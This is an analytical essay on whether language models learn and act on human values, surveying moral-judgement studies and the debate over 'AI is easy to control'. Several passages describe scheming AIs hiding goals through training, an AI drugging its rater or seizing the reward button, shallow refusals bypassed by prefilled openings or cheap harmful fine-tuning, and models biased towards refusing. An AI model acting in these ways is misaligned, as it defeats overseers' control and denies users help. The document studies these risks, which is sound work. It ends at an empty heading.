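People might rate an answer highly because it is well written. In an earlier experiment, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who wrote them, and GPT-4's were rated higher than people's. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* objects that the human evaluations came from university students, that there were only ten pairs of evaluations, and that GPT-4's style accounts for its lead. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be skeptical of studies of this kind because The Ethicist's questions are so difficult. The GPT-4o ratings are decent evidence that the model knew what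 Americans consider good advice, which is itself a fact about human values, but weak evidence that it was better at ethics than Appiah.

A more direct test is to give people and models the same cases and compare their judgements. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes one such test, led by Matthew Grizzard. His team had 940 people rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, then asked two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, to predict the average ratings. The predictions were highly correlated with the real ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral actions as better than people did and bad actions as worse, and they used only a small part of the scale.

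Both results can be true because correlation mostly reflects whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Suppose people rate four actions 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and a model rates them 1, 1, 9 and 9. The correlation is about 0.89, even though the model gives the two bad actions the same rating. That would matter if an AI used the ratings as utilities. If it rated shoplifting and assault as equally bad, it would accept a 50% chance of an assault to avoid a 60% chance of shoplifting. Getting the order roughly right is enough for many everyday choices, but not for choices that involve weighing risks.

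### Biases that training adds

Models' moral choices also differ from people's. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the 9 dilemmas where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models chose more altruistically than people did. The other 13 were moral dilemmas that required a choice between acting and doing nothing. People tend to favour doing nothing when both options could cause harm, which psychologists call omission bias, and the models showed this bias much more strongly.

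Most of the models also tended to answer "no", whatever the question was. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. It is contradictory to answer "no" to both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?", but the models tended to do so. Cheung and colleagues confirmed the biases in two further studies, one with 474 people and a second with 491 that used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

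PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that these biases were absent from a pretrained version of Meta's Llama and from Centaur, a version of Llama trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. So the biases probably came from the post-training that turned the models into chatbots. A developer who penalizes harmful advice more often than unhelpful advice could easily train a model to favor answering "no".

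This complicates the critics' account, because in this case post-training seems to have made the model's judgements less human. A chatbot that is too reluctant to act does only modest harm, but nobody intended the change, and finding it took careful experiments.

Models also pick up other human quirks from their training text. People are more willing to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley onto one person than to push that person onto the tracks, even if the same number of people die. *A moral Turing test* (2026) found the same pattern in two old OpenAI models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. No developer would have written that distinction into a list of principles, so this is some evidence that models learn how people judge, not only the rules they state.

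All of these models are at least a generation old, and newer ones may have different faults. A more basic worry is that the tests may not measure a stable property of the model. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) asked models whom a self-driving car should save. Like people, the models generally favoured humans over pets and saving more lives over fewer, but their preferences were more uncompromising. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) showed that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld".

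That conclusion is more convincing for close dilemmas than for easy cases. If a model only slightly prefers one of two terrible options, relabelling them might reverse its preference, and the same may be true of people. Relabelling is much less likely to make a chatbot recommend burning down a hospital. But someone who wants to use a model's judgements as a specification of human values needs those judgements to be stable in close cases too.

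### Whose preferences they are

Studies by Dillion, Aharoni, Cheung and their colleagues all compared models with Americans. The people who wrote the pretraining text are a different group, whoever wrote the most online and in print. The raters who compare answers are a third group, and the people who write a company's principles are a fourth, much smaller one. When a model's answers match those of "people", the match could be with any of these groups.

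Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested whether models have a consistent cultural outlook in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). Researchers often give a model a social science survey and report which country's answers it matches best. Khan and colleagues found that the match changed a great deal when they changed the question format. A model that agreed with a culture on some issues didn't reliably agree with it on others, and telling a model to answer from a particular culture's perspective had erratic effects. A finding that a model has American values may therefore partly reflect how the survey was designed.

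*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines the reward model, the network that scores answers. Developers normally build it from a pretrained language model, so it starts out with whatever that model learned. Among ten openly available reward models, those built on Llama tended to favour words about agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about communion, such as love and belonging. The difference remained even when the researchers trained both kinds on the same preference data in the same way.

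This supports the critics' claim that much of what a model values comes from pretraining. It also means the raters don't fully control the result. Two companies could collect the same comparisons from the same raters and still end up with assistants that have somewhat different priorities. Whether that is a problem depends on how closely an AI's values must match human values. Some people care more about achievement and others more about belonging, and a world shaped by either group would still have both.

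### How little post-training is needed

The critics' account also predicts that a little post-training should have a large effect. The classic evidence is *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023), in which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, without reinforcement learning. On 300 new prompts, people judged the model's answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, 43% of the time. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which format to use with users.

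More recent experiments have found even smaller changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mukherjee and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning altered only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters and left the rest almost unchanged. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris and colleagues froze a model with about 8 billion parameters and trained just 13 new numbers (26 bytes in total). The model then solved 91% of a standard set of school maths problems. Because 26 bytes is too little information to teach arithmetic, the model must already have known how to do nearly all of it.

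None of these results shows that developers can change a model's aims (the outcomes its choices tend to bring about) as easily as its style (such as length, politeness and layout). An assistant could answer in neat paragraphs with a caring tone and still recommend whatever kept the user talking longest. The 43% figure for LIMA comes from people comparing individual answers, so it mostly reflects knowledge and presentation. Solving maths problems is a skill that would also be useful to an AI with terrible aims, so it doesn't show that a model's aims are good.

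Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples in the LIMA experiment dealt with harmful requests, yet the model responded safely to 80% of the 30 sensitive prompts that Zhou and colleagues gave it. It handled only 6 of the 10 prompts with malicious intent safely, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implied.

Researchers have better evidence that some safety training is shallow. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues compared models before and after safety training and found that the differences were concentrated in the first few words of an answer. The training had taught the models to begin with a refusal. If an attacker supplied the opening of a helpful answer instead, the model often continued it and gave the harmful information. They reduced the problem by training a model on answers that begin by complying with a harmful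 request and then turn into refusals, so the shallowness came partly from the choice of training data.

Evidence about a model's aims can come from its choices instead of its wording. In *LLMs as Machini Moralis*, researchers trained models on small datasets of decisions made according to one of two utility functions. The first counts only the agent's own payoff, while the second also counts what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Suppose that leaving a shared kitchen dirty saves you ten minutes whatever your flatmates do, but everyone is worse off if they all leave it dirty. An agent with the first utility function leaves the kitchen dirty, while one with the second may clean it because it considers what would happen if everybody left it dirty. Training moved the models' choices towards those of the corresponding agent. The researchers then tested the same models on dilemmas about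 self-driving cars and on setting prices in a competitive market. The models' factual accuracy had hardly changed.

That is closer to a change of aims than anything in LIMA, because the training affected which options the models chose. But the choices were hypothetical and made in settings that resemble economics exercises. An agent, like a person, might share in an exercise but not when it controls real money.

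Small updates can also make a model worse. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed most of the restraint from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Aydin and colleagues compare present methods to "putting lipstick on a pig" and argue that developers should build values into the pretraining data. Developers can use small updates to correct mistakes they discover, but later training for another purpose might accidentally undo those corrections. If the model is publicly available for fine-tuning, almost anyone could afford to undo them deliberately.

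### Pope and Belrose's case

The 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* is the fullest defence of the critics' mechanism. In it, Pope and Belrose put the chance that AI causes human extinction at about 1%. They argue that developers have more control over an AI than parents have over a child. Parents can't adjust a child's brain cells directly, so they rely on rewards, punishments and good examples, and most children still grow up fairly decent. AI developers can use gradient descent to adjust every parameter of a model. They can also reset the model to an earlier state, run thousands of experiments on it and place it in simulated situations, and it will remember none of this.

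Pope and Belrose think these methods would also work against a hidden plan. They argue that if a network used some of its parameters to plot against its developers, gradient descent would tend to repurpose those parameters to improve performance, since plotting would use them without any benefit in training.

Their other main argument is that a growing AI should learn morality well before it learns anything that would let it overpower humanity, because morality is simpler. Almost everyone in a society understands its basic values, and children learn them within a few years, so these values can't be very complicated. Science and technology can become far more complicated because different specialists each learn a part. An AI that already has good values would help its developers preserve them, and each generation of AIs could then help people control the next one.

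The prediction about timing has held up well for knowledge of human values. GPT-4o could give moral advice that Americans found as good as Appiah's, even though it was nowhere near able to take over the world. The argument about children is weaker, because what a child learns quickly may be simple only for a human brain. Children also learn their first language within a few years, yet linguists have spent decades trying to write down the full grammar of English.

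Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to work like the brain, makes a related objection in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He thinks children turn out decent mainly because evolution gave them drives such as compassion and a wish to fit in. He finds it almost as absurd to credit their parents for this as to credit parents for the four chambers of a child's heart. He guesses that the drives behind compassion would fit into a few hundred lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are.

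Byrnes adds that ratings don't recover these drives. For example, the innate basis of laughter probably involves hormones and signals in the brain's hypothalamus, and is nothing like an adult's sense of humour. Raters' judgements teach a reward model adult preferences. Byrnes is willing to believe that the model captures those quite well, but he wants Pope and Belrose to argue for that directly. The studies above suggest that it captures them roughly, with some odd biases.

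Another reply, *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, disputes the arguments about both hidden plans and timing. As in the argument about scheming, an AI with almost any goal could behave as training rewards, leaving gradient descent no error to correct. Good values that a weak model learned early also might not last. If further training built a more capable system for pursuing goals inside the network, nothing in particular would make gradient descent connect that system to the old values, because it could earn just as much reward with different ones.

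Neither side has shown what gradient descent does in this situation. The formula for π\* gives some support to Pope and Belrose, because the penalty discourages a model from abandoning its old behaviour when doing so doesn't increase its reward. But the penalty depends only on the model's outputs, so a model could swap one goal for another without increasing it if its answers in training stayed the same.

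*Some quick thoughts* also doubts that moral judgement is enough to keep a powerful AI safe. Language models can judge consequences described to them, but, like people, they may not foresee the consequences of a plan from a much more intelligent system. If an AI proposed a new chemical for purifying water, a model with excellent values might approve it without realising that it would make people infertile ten years later. One commenter suggested attaching a description of the consequences to each plan, then pointed out that the AI could make the description misleading.

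### Training methods that don't exist yet

Byrnes's main objection is that Pope and Belrose's evidence is about language models. He expects the most powerful future AIs to work more like the human brain, and he asks them to disavow their essay if that happens. He is less worried about systems that developers train much like today's models. For those, he says he often finds both the optimistic and the pessimistic arguments plausible.

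A brain-like AI of this kind would learn by reinforcement throughout its life, with one part of the system proposing plans and another part predicting how good they are. Byrnes thinks several of Pope and Belrose's points would fail for it:

- **Controlling what it sees.** A person can lie in bed, think about string theory and come to an important conclusion without seeing anything new. An AI that could do this would be hard to steer by choosing its inputs.
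- **Removing secret plans.** People can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and their brains don't necessarily erase it, even though they think millions of other thoughts in the meantime.
- **Repeating experiments.** If an AI keeps learning, it changes whenever it does anything, even reading the morning paper. Tests on last week's version might no longer apply.
- **Learning by imitation.** A pretrained language model produces whatever text it expects to see. People copy each other only when they want to, so a brain-like AI might understand human behaviour perfectly and have no tendency to copy it.

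Post-training takes so few resources because a pretrained model already produces human-like answers, some of them good, and the ratings only have to favour the good ones. An AI that learned mainly by trial and error would not have these human answers to start from. Like Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, it might find effective plans that no person would have considered.

Belrose replied that she and Pope never assumed that future AI would resemble a language model. She thinks their arguments hold whenever developers adjust an AI's parameters directly, and that developers could let an AI keep learning during the experiments and observe the results. That answers the point about the morning paper fairly well, since a developer who had watched a hundred copies of an AI learn for a month would know something about how the next copy will change, but her reply doesn't restore the advantage that comes from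 pretraining on human text.

Nobody has built a brain-like AI of the kind Byrnes describes, so this disagreement is mostly about forecasts. But developers already combine pretraining with reinforcement learning on tasks, and the more of a model's behaviour comes from that reinforcement learning, the less the evidence from text prediction applies to it.

Byrnes also thinks that an easy technical solution wouldn't bring the risk down to 1%, because some people would still build an AI that badly wants something, in order to win a war, make money or see what happens. In *Foom & Doom 2*, from 2025, he again argues that controlling brain-like AI will be hard, but says he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. One of the three disagreements he lists with Yudkowsky is about how narrow the target is. So someone can expect serious trouble from future training methods without accepting the whole narrow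 target argument.

### Extrapolating from weak systems to strong ones

Soares's reply, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), argues that good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence of how more capable ones would behave. He compares Pope and Belrose to someone who bred squirrels to reproduce well and then cited their large families as proof that they would never invent birth control. Squirrels aren't clever enough to invent it, so they would have large families whether or not cleverer squirrels would use it.

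He says nobody disputes that an AI will be able to predict what people want. He expects an AI to care about things that match human wishes in the narrow conditions of training but stop matching them when the AI becomes more capable and has new options. The AI could then know what people want without wanting it too, just as people who use contraception know how to have more children but would rather not.

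Soares illustrates this with the mathematician John von Neumann. Suppose developers trained an AI to think like von Neumann, using a record of his thoughts in many situations. The AI might copy his habits of thought perfectly, including that of questioning his own assumptions. It could then notice that it isn't human, that it can calculate far faster than he could, and that strangers are trying to use it for their own purposes. It might decide to work out what it really wants before helping them. Because it is a different kind of mind, the same way of thinking could lead it to a different conclusion than von Neumann's.

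Soares also doubts that experiments on weak systems can settle the matter. Newton's mechanics passed many tests but still failed at very high speeds, and scientists were able to discover the failure and replace the theory. He argues that the first theory of how AI motivations change would face its real test when an AI had a genuine chance to overpower people, and that if the theory was wrong, people would not get a second attempt.

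The squirrel comparison is right that evidence counts only if the two sides expected different results. A model's good behavior is weak evidence when it has no opportunity to behave badly. But the comparison doesn't apply to all the evidence so far. Models extend their training to languages and problems that developers never covered, and this could have gone much worse. The cases where they fail to do so are also informative. Astronomers noticed a small error in the orbit Newton's theory predicted for Mercury decades before Einstein explained it, and researchers may get similar warnings if AIs become more capable gradually.

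Pope answered in the comments that Soares had misread the essay. By calling AIs "white boxes", he and Belrose meant that gradient descent can act on every parameter, which gives developers more control even if nobody understands how the network works. Pope said they had also argued that human values are easy for a network to connect to its decisions, not just to learn, so as AIs become more capable, developers should get one with good values before they get one that could destroy civilisation by itself.

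If Pope is right about the order, Soares's unrepeatable test matters less, because the AI that faces it will already want the right things. A commenter objected that the essay's examples all showed models judging actions or understanding moral rules, and none showed models caring about the result.

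## Whether a model that knows human values will act on them

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that people can now get a usable measure of human values from a model, and that this was supposed to be a hard problem in its own right. His argument doesn't depend on whether models care about anything.

### Barnett's argument

Barnett doesn't claim that MIRI expected AIs to misunderstand human values. He says several times that its researchers never thought so, though many critics answered as if he had claimed it. His argument has four steps:

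1. MIRI's researchers thought two separate tasks would be hard. One was to specify a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. The other was to make an AI care about maximising that function.
2. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as reliably as an average person, at least when someone describes them in text.
3. Anyone can ask GPT-4 a question and read the answer, so it comes close to supplying the function.
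4. Specifying values has therefore turned out easier than MIRI's researchers expected, and they should be somewhat more hopeful about making AI safe.

An AI could understand people perfectly and still lie to them or say nothing, in which case nobody could use what it knew. A function, by contrast, has to return an answer whenever a program calls it. If the Outcome Pump could have called GPT-4 to score possible futures, the user wouldn't have needed to forbid explosions, because the model would have given a low score to any future in which the mother was dead.

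Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 wants good outcomes. He regards making an AI care about them as the harder problem, which nobody has solved. He also allows that a function only as good as a human judge might contain strange errors that appear when a superintelligence optimises it to the extreme.

### What MIRI's researchers had written

Much of Barnett's evidence comes from a talk that Soares gave in 2017. Soares discussed the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. He then said that the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning what to value and in connecting the result correctly to the part of the AI that chooses actions.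 Barnett takes this as a plain statement that there were two hard tasks.

Barnett also discusses "The genie knows, but doesn't care", a 2013 essay by MIRI's Rob Bensinger. He points out that the AI in the essay follows its utility function exactly, although the title sounds as if the genie understands its instructions and disobeys them. The programmers write that function before they fully understand human values, and the AI keeps maximising it even after it understands those values better than they did. They can't solve this by telling the AI to become good once it is clever enough, because they would have to write that instruction in code too, and Bensinger says there is "no ghost in the machine" to work out what they meant. GPT-4 works out what people mean fairly reliably, which is why Barnett thinks the evidence has changed.

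Barnett's most direct support comes from an encyclopedia entry he attributes to Yudkowsky. According to the entry, a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value "probably solves the whole problem" of identifying values. But GPT-4 is some distance from that function, because it takes a few paragraphs of text, which may leave out whatever matters most, and returns something like an ordinary person's first reaction.

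MIRI's researchers can also cite their earlier work. Soares warned in the abstract of his paper on value learning that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". MIRI made the same point in its technical agenda, using the example of contraception.

These passages are compatible with Barnett's history, since he says MIRI worried about both tasks. The two sides differ more over how much each task mattered. Soares estimated that choosing something worth optimising was less than 20% of the problem.

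MIRI's researchers concede one failed prediction. They didn't expect AIs to become this good with language before they could match people at science in general. Years earlier, Yudkowsky had praised the line that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If he had been right, language ability would have come too late to help anyone specify values. Instead, it came early enough for developers to use, which is good news even if it solves only the smaller part of the problem.

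### Prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a person will approve of. He distinguishes an AI's predictions from its preferences. He thinks it is hard to get even a simple goal into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder and more dangerous.

Yudkowsky compares better predictions to better ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need good bearings if anyone could build it, but progress on bearings is no reason to expect that anyone will. Likewise, a model has to represent human values in some form before it can pursue them, but he thinks this was always the easy part.

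In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his story about wishes, pointing out that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI. He said he would have used an AI as the central example if the story had been about what AIs can't understand. Barnett replied under the story that Yudkowsky had missed his point again. He argued that if developers have a function that reliably rates how good any outcome is, they no longer have to make an AI care about something complicated. They only have to make it care about "the output of this function", which is simple to refer to.

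Yudkowsky objected that nobody can connect a function directly to an AI's preferences. The function has to take a physical form, such as a person who presses a button when things go well. An AI that experimented with the button would discover that it could drug the person, or build a robot to take over the button. Barnett is more optimistic that supervisors can stay in control, because checking work is usually easier than doing it and tools without goals of their own can help check it.

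A commenter used an example from biology to explain the gap between having a function and installing a goal. Alice wants to grow meat from cow cells, and she estimates that a suitable cell needs about 500 particular gene variants. Then someone publishes a formula that scores any genome for how well its cells will grow. Alice can now describe her target simply, as "whatever gets the top score". But she still has no way of editing 500 genes, and having the formula doesn't change her cells.

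That fairly describes the worst case, in which developers have a perfect specification but no way to use it. Another commenter replied that developers are no longer in that position, because they have several plausible ways to use what a model has learned to direct its behaviour. Post-training is the obvious one. Developers are now more like Alice would be if she could change most of the genes roughly as she wished but couldn't read the genome afterwards to check.

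### Mistakes that training corrects

A defender of MIRI's position argued that we should expect preferences to be harder to get right than beliefs, because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has bad preferences. An AI that reasons badly about economics will make bad predictions, and the same flaw will probably harm its astrophysics too, so training that improves one tends to improve the other. But an AI can predict a comet's orbit accurately without caring about human welfare.

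To illustrate this, the defender imagines developers who want an AI to fill the universe with diamonds. Three things could go wrong:

- The AI might be a schemer that wants to calculate digits of pi and makes diamonds only because it expects this to help it do so later.
- Practice at one video game tends to make an AI better at others, but it doesn't make the AI care more about diamonds.
- If the AI came to like carbon atoms, it would be part of the way to the right goal, but nothing would push it the rest of the way.

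Another commenter replied that training can punish bad behaviour as strongly as false beliefs, for example if half of the training examples reward good conduct. The commenter also disputed the claim that a half-learned value gets no further correction. A model that has learned "don't lie" but not "it's all right to lie to Nazis" will get some cases wrong, and training will correct those mistakes, much as a robot that can stumble forward goes on to learn to walk properly.

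Both are right, but about different errors. Rewards can correct a preference that changes what the AI does in some training example, but they can't correct a hidden wish to calculate pi if it never affects what the AI does in training. The CoinRun agent's error was hidden in the same way until the researchers moved the coin.

Developers also have to know which answer is right before they can reward it, whereas a weather forecast can be checked against the next day's weather without relying on anyone's judgement. This difference is smaller for language models, because they learn most of their beliefs from text, and a model that repeats a popular myth may predict that text very well.

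### Phoning a friend

One reader summarised Barnett's position by describing a program with an instruction to call GPT and ask it what's good. That instruction takes very few bits, however complicated human values are. Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary.

MIRI's side replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is just as short. Nobody thinks that being able to phone a stranger solves much of the problem of controlling a superintelligence. Phoning a moral philosopher wouldn't solve it either. So anyone who finds GPT-4 very encouraging needs to explain how it helps more than a phone call would.

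A decent answer to this is that a stranger on the telephone doesn't know the situation, couldn't take it all in and thinks slowly. If each call took five minutes, asking about a million plans would take more than nine years without a break. A model can judge that many plans quickly, and an AI built from the same model could use the judge's knowledge while forming its plans. But the comparison does show that the value of a short instruction depends on how good the judge is, and on whether the AI acts on the judgement or finds ways to influence it.

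Part of MIRI's doubt is about what the judge should be judging. A commenter who had read the whole exchange thought the two sides were using "human values" in different senses. Barnett means what you learn by asking people what they value or what they would do. MIRI's researchers often mean what people would value on reflection. Yudkowsky calls one version of this coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought for longer.

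A merchant in 1700 might have said sincerely that there was nothing wrong with the slave trade. A model that reported his answer would accurately describe his stated values, though he might have rejected that answer after years of honest thought. GPT-4 could describe what people say they value. The commenter thought that working out what they would value on reflection would take as much originality as inventing things in science and engineering, which was far beyond GPT-4, and wasn't even sure that "what people would value on reflection" is a coherent idea.

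Barnett replied that MIRI had also discussed a less ambitious project, an AI that carries out limited tasks such as curing cancer without killing the patients. Such an AI needs to know which side effects people would object to, but it doesn't need to know the final truth about ethics. Yet Yudkowsky had written that aiming for this instead might only reduce the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Barnett thinks GPT-4 is clear progress on this project. That seems right, since GPT-4 is good at noticing what a request leaves unsaid.

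Soares wasn't persuaded that such abilities extend far enough. He says the hard part of specifying values is finding a concept that stays good when something optimises hard for it, rather than knowing to call an ambulance when a friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He doesn't think people can find such a concept directly either, but he says careful people could do it indirectly, by referring to whatever humanity would decide after reflection.

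Barnett said that a model could use the same indirect method. Soares answered that it matters whose reflection the AI consults, because small flaws in a model's understanding of how people do philosophy could lead the reflection to very different conclusions.

Barnett asked what future models would be unable to do. Soares said he didn't expect the next generation of models, if trained only on text from before 1990, to invent an indirect method of this kind when asked what a superintelligence should do. He called this only a loose test of the ability he cares about. A model could also fail it and still judge ordinary plans well, since very few people have come up with such methods.

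### Twenty bits

Conditional complexity, written K(V | W), is the length of the shortest program that produces V when given W. Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity is the same measure without W. Here V is a function that ranks outcomes as people would, and W is an AI's world model, which is everything it has learned about how the world works.

Suppose W contains a million concepts and V is one of them. A program can pick it out by its number on the list, which takes

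log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bits

Yudkowsky's stand-in figure for describing human values from nothing was 13,333 bits, so the world model makes the description more than 600 times shorter. The information hasn't gone away. Up to a small correction,

K(V) ≤ K(W) + K(V | W)

and K(W) may be enormous. But pretraining supplies W anyway, so the developers only have to supply the last 20 bits.

Concepts that are more likely to be needed can have shorter numbers in the list. In an efficient code, a concept with probability *p* of being the one you need takes −log₂(*p*) bits. If "helpful" has a one in a thousand chance, it takes about 10 bits.

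| What the developers start from | Bits still needed | Chance of a random hit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13,333 | about 1 in 10^4,013 |
| A million learned concepts | 20 | 1 in a million |
| A thousand concepts that fit all the training examples | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

This supports the critics' reply, because a few hundred ratings could easily contain 20 bits of information. It also shows that a short description isn't enough by itself, because if developers had no influence over which concept became the AI's goal, a one-in-a-million chance would be almost as hopeless as the chance in the first row.

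The ratings also have to contain the 20 bits needed to pick the right concept out of a million. If a thousand of those concepts agree with every rating, the ratings have supplied only about 10 bits, and more ratings of the same sort will add none. For example, "what is good for the user" and "what the rater will think is good for the user" agree whenever the rater is right. To separate them, developers need cases in which the rater is wrong and somebody else knows it. Soares recalls Yudkowsky describing an AI that would look for such cases itself, by constructing an example that looks good to people but isn't and seeing how they rated it.

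A good world model also makes every other goal easier to describe. One researcher in the discussion therefore argued that only relative complexity matters, as in Hubinger's version of the counting argument. If the intended goal takes 20 bits and "get high ratings" takes 18, a bias towards short descriptions favours ratings by 4 to 1. The researcher added that "predict the next word" may be particularly easy to describe, and that language models could turn out to have that goal.

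The researcher concluded that a better world model doesn't help, but it can help considerably against a particular rival goal. Suppose that without a world model, the intended goal would take 13,333 bits to specify and the rival 13,000. The odds would then favour the rival by 2^333 to 1, or about 10^100 to 1, which no realistic amount of training data could overcome. Training can overcome odds of 4 to 1. These figures are only illustrative, and many rivals could together pose a serious problem even if each had only a small advantage.

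### The pointers problem

The 20-bit calculation assumes that human values are on the AI's list of concepts and that developers can find them there. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the difficulty with these assumptions the pointers problem. People mostly care about things they infer rather than observe, such as whether a friend is happy. These things are variables in a person's model of the world. To specify them for an AI, developers need to know which variables in the AI's model, or which features of the physical world, correspond to them.

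An AI's model of the world may not contain a variable that matches what a person values. Someone who wants her grandmother's ghost to be at peace has a real preference about something that doesn't exist, so an AI with an accurate model won't have a variable for the ghost. It could have one for her belief in the ghost, but she might be appalled if the AI satisfied her by changing what she believed.

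In other cases the AI's concept is similar to the human one but not the same. Someone who asks for a fusion power generator probably imagines a machine with shielding and an off switch. A very capable AI might think about fusion more abstractly and leave out such details, so its concept of a generator could include designs that no engineer would accept. Both would use the same words, and they might talk for a long time before the difference came up.

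This is why commenters on the pointers problem distinguished two meanings of "the AI understands what I mean." The AI's concept for a word might cover exactly the same things in the world as yours, or the AI might only be very good at predicting what you'll say and do when you use the word. Language models have been tested mostly on this kind of prediction, and doing well at it doesn't guarantee that their concepts match ours.

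A language model has plenty of evidence about what people mean by "easy to understand", because people constantly describe books and instructions that way. One sceptic about shared concepts doubts that an AI would have such a concept, since easiness depends on the mind doing the understanding. The sceptic does expect an AI's concept of an electron to be much like ours, because electrons are there to be discovered. The doubt about "easy to understand" may be right for an AI that learned from physics experiments instead of human writing.

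Even if an AI has the right concept of human values, developers still have to make it act on that concept. Wentworth imagines an AI trained to get its user to press a button as often as possible. The user promises to press the button in return for a design for a fusion generator. The AI may know exactly what the user wants and still hand over a design with a dangerous side effect, if the user won't notice until after pressing the button.

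One reader objected that getting a model to act on human values is a separate problem of motivation. Suppose you explain human happiness to an alien until you both agree completely on what it is, but the alien still doesn't care about it. You have successfully referred to happiness, but the alien has no reason to promote it. How you could give it one depends on the alien. One might obey any clear command, another might need rewards for good behaviour, and a third might change only after brain surgery.

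Wentworth replied that the same difficulty comes up with all three methods. The commands have to include everything the alien wouldn't guess, the rewards have to go to the right behaviour rather than something that resembles it, and the surgeon has to find the right cells. The division is still useful for language models, because the evidence that they share our concepts is much better than the evidence about which concept post-training reinforces.

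### How anyone could tell

One commenter asked Yudkowsky how he knows that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Pretraining rewards prediction, but knowing how a network learned doesn't tell us what happens inside it. People who say that a model "doesn't really care" should be able to name something they would expect to observe if it did.

The line between prediction and preference isn't clear in people either. Children learn right from wrong partly by predicting how others will react, and those predictions come to guide what they do. Developers do something comparable when they turn a pretrained language model into a reward model, since the knowledge that helped it predict text now helps it evaluate answers. But the reward model only gives scores, and Yudkowsky asks whether a model trained on those scores will come to share the reward model's standards.

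A more sceptical commenter doubted that anything in a single pass through a network is complex enough to count as a system of motives. When someone asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous chemical, the first word of the reply, "Sorry" or "Here", mostly determines whether it refuses, and the model produces that word in one pass. A person might wonder who is asking and why, think about the consequences, decide, and then reconsider while writing the answer. Newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer aren't limited to one pass, so the objection is weaker than it was in 2023.

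Another participant, who strongly agrees that prediction was never the issue, gave the most useful answer. This person thinks that current models *do* care about people's preferences, but isn't sure that powerful ones will do so robustly. Powerful models would have to care about nothing that conflicts with those preferences, extend them correctly to new situations, and keep to them under much stronger optimisation. The participant would be encouraged if developers could make a model that nobody can trick into misbehaving, even without separate filters on its inputs and outputs. Both sides could test that without first agreeing on what caring is.

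### A claim that alignment is tractable

A 2026 essay goes further than Barnett and claims that language models have proved alignment tractable. Its author divides the problem into choosing values, loading them into a system, making sure nothing erases them, and making sure the system applies them acceptably across many situations and over long periods. The author thinks developers couldn't seriously study the other parts until they had some success with loading, and that they now have it.

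The essay's main evidence is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made in 2022 by training GPT-3 on examples and ratings. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The essay also describes a child who asks a chatbot how to find the farm where the family's dog went to live. Although nobody had written a rule for this case, the chatbot inferred that the dog had probably died and told the child to ask their parents.

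The author claims only that the problem is "tractable" and says it isn't solved. Users can still trick models into breaking their rules, and models sometimes fail without being tricked. A chatbot with no lasting memory also has to keep to its values for only one conversation, which the author calls the easiest possible version of the problem. These caveats are sensible, but the InstructGPT comparison shows only that training made a model give answers people like. An AI whose only goal was to please its raters would also do well on it.

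The author's account of the history is less reliable. The author says that no reviewer of Bostrom's book objected to his account of how hard it is to define happiness for a computer, but Ernest Davis came close to objecting in his review, where he made a comparison to computer vision. The author also says that much or all earlier thinking about AI risk assumed that people couldn't convey their values to a computer. MIRI's researchers would reply that they assumed only that conveying values wouldn't make the computer adopt them.

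### Comparing stated values with choices

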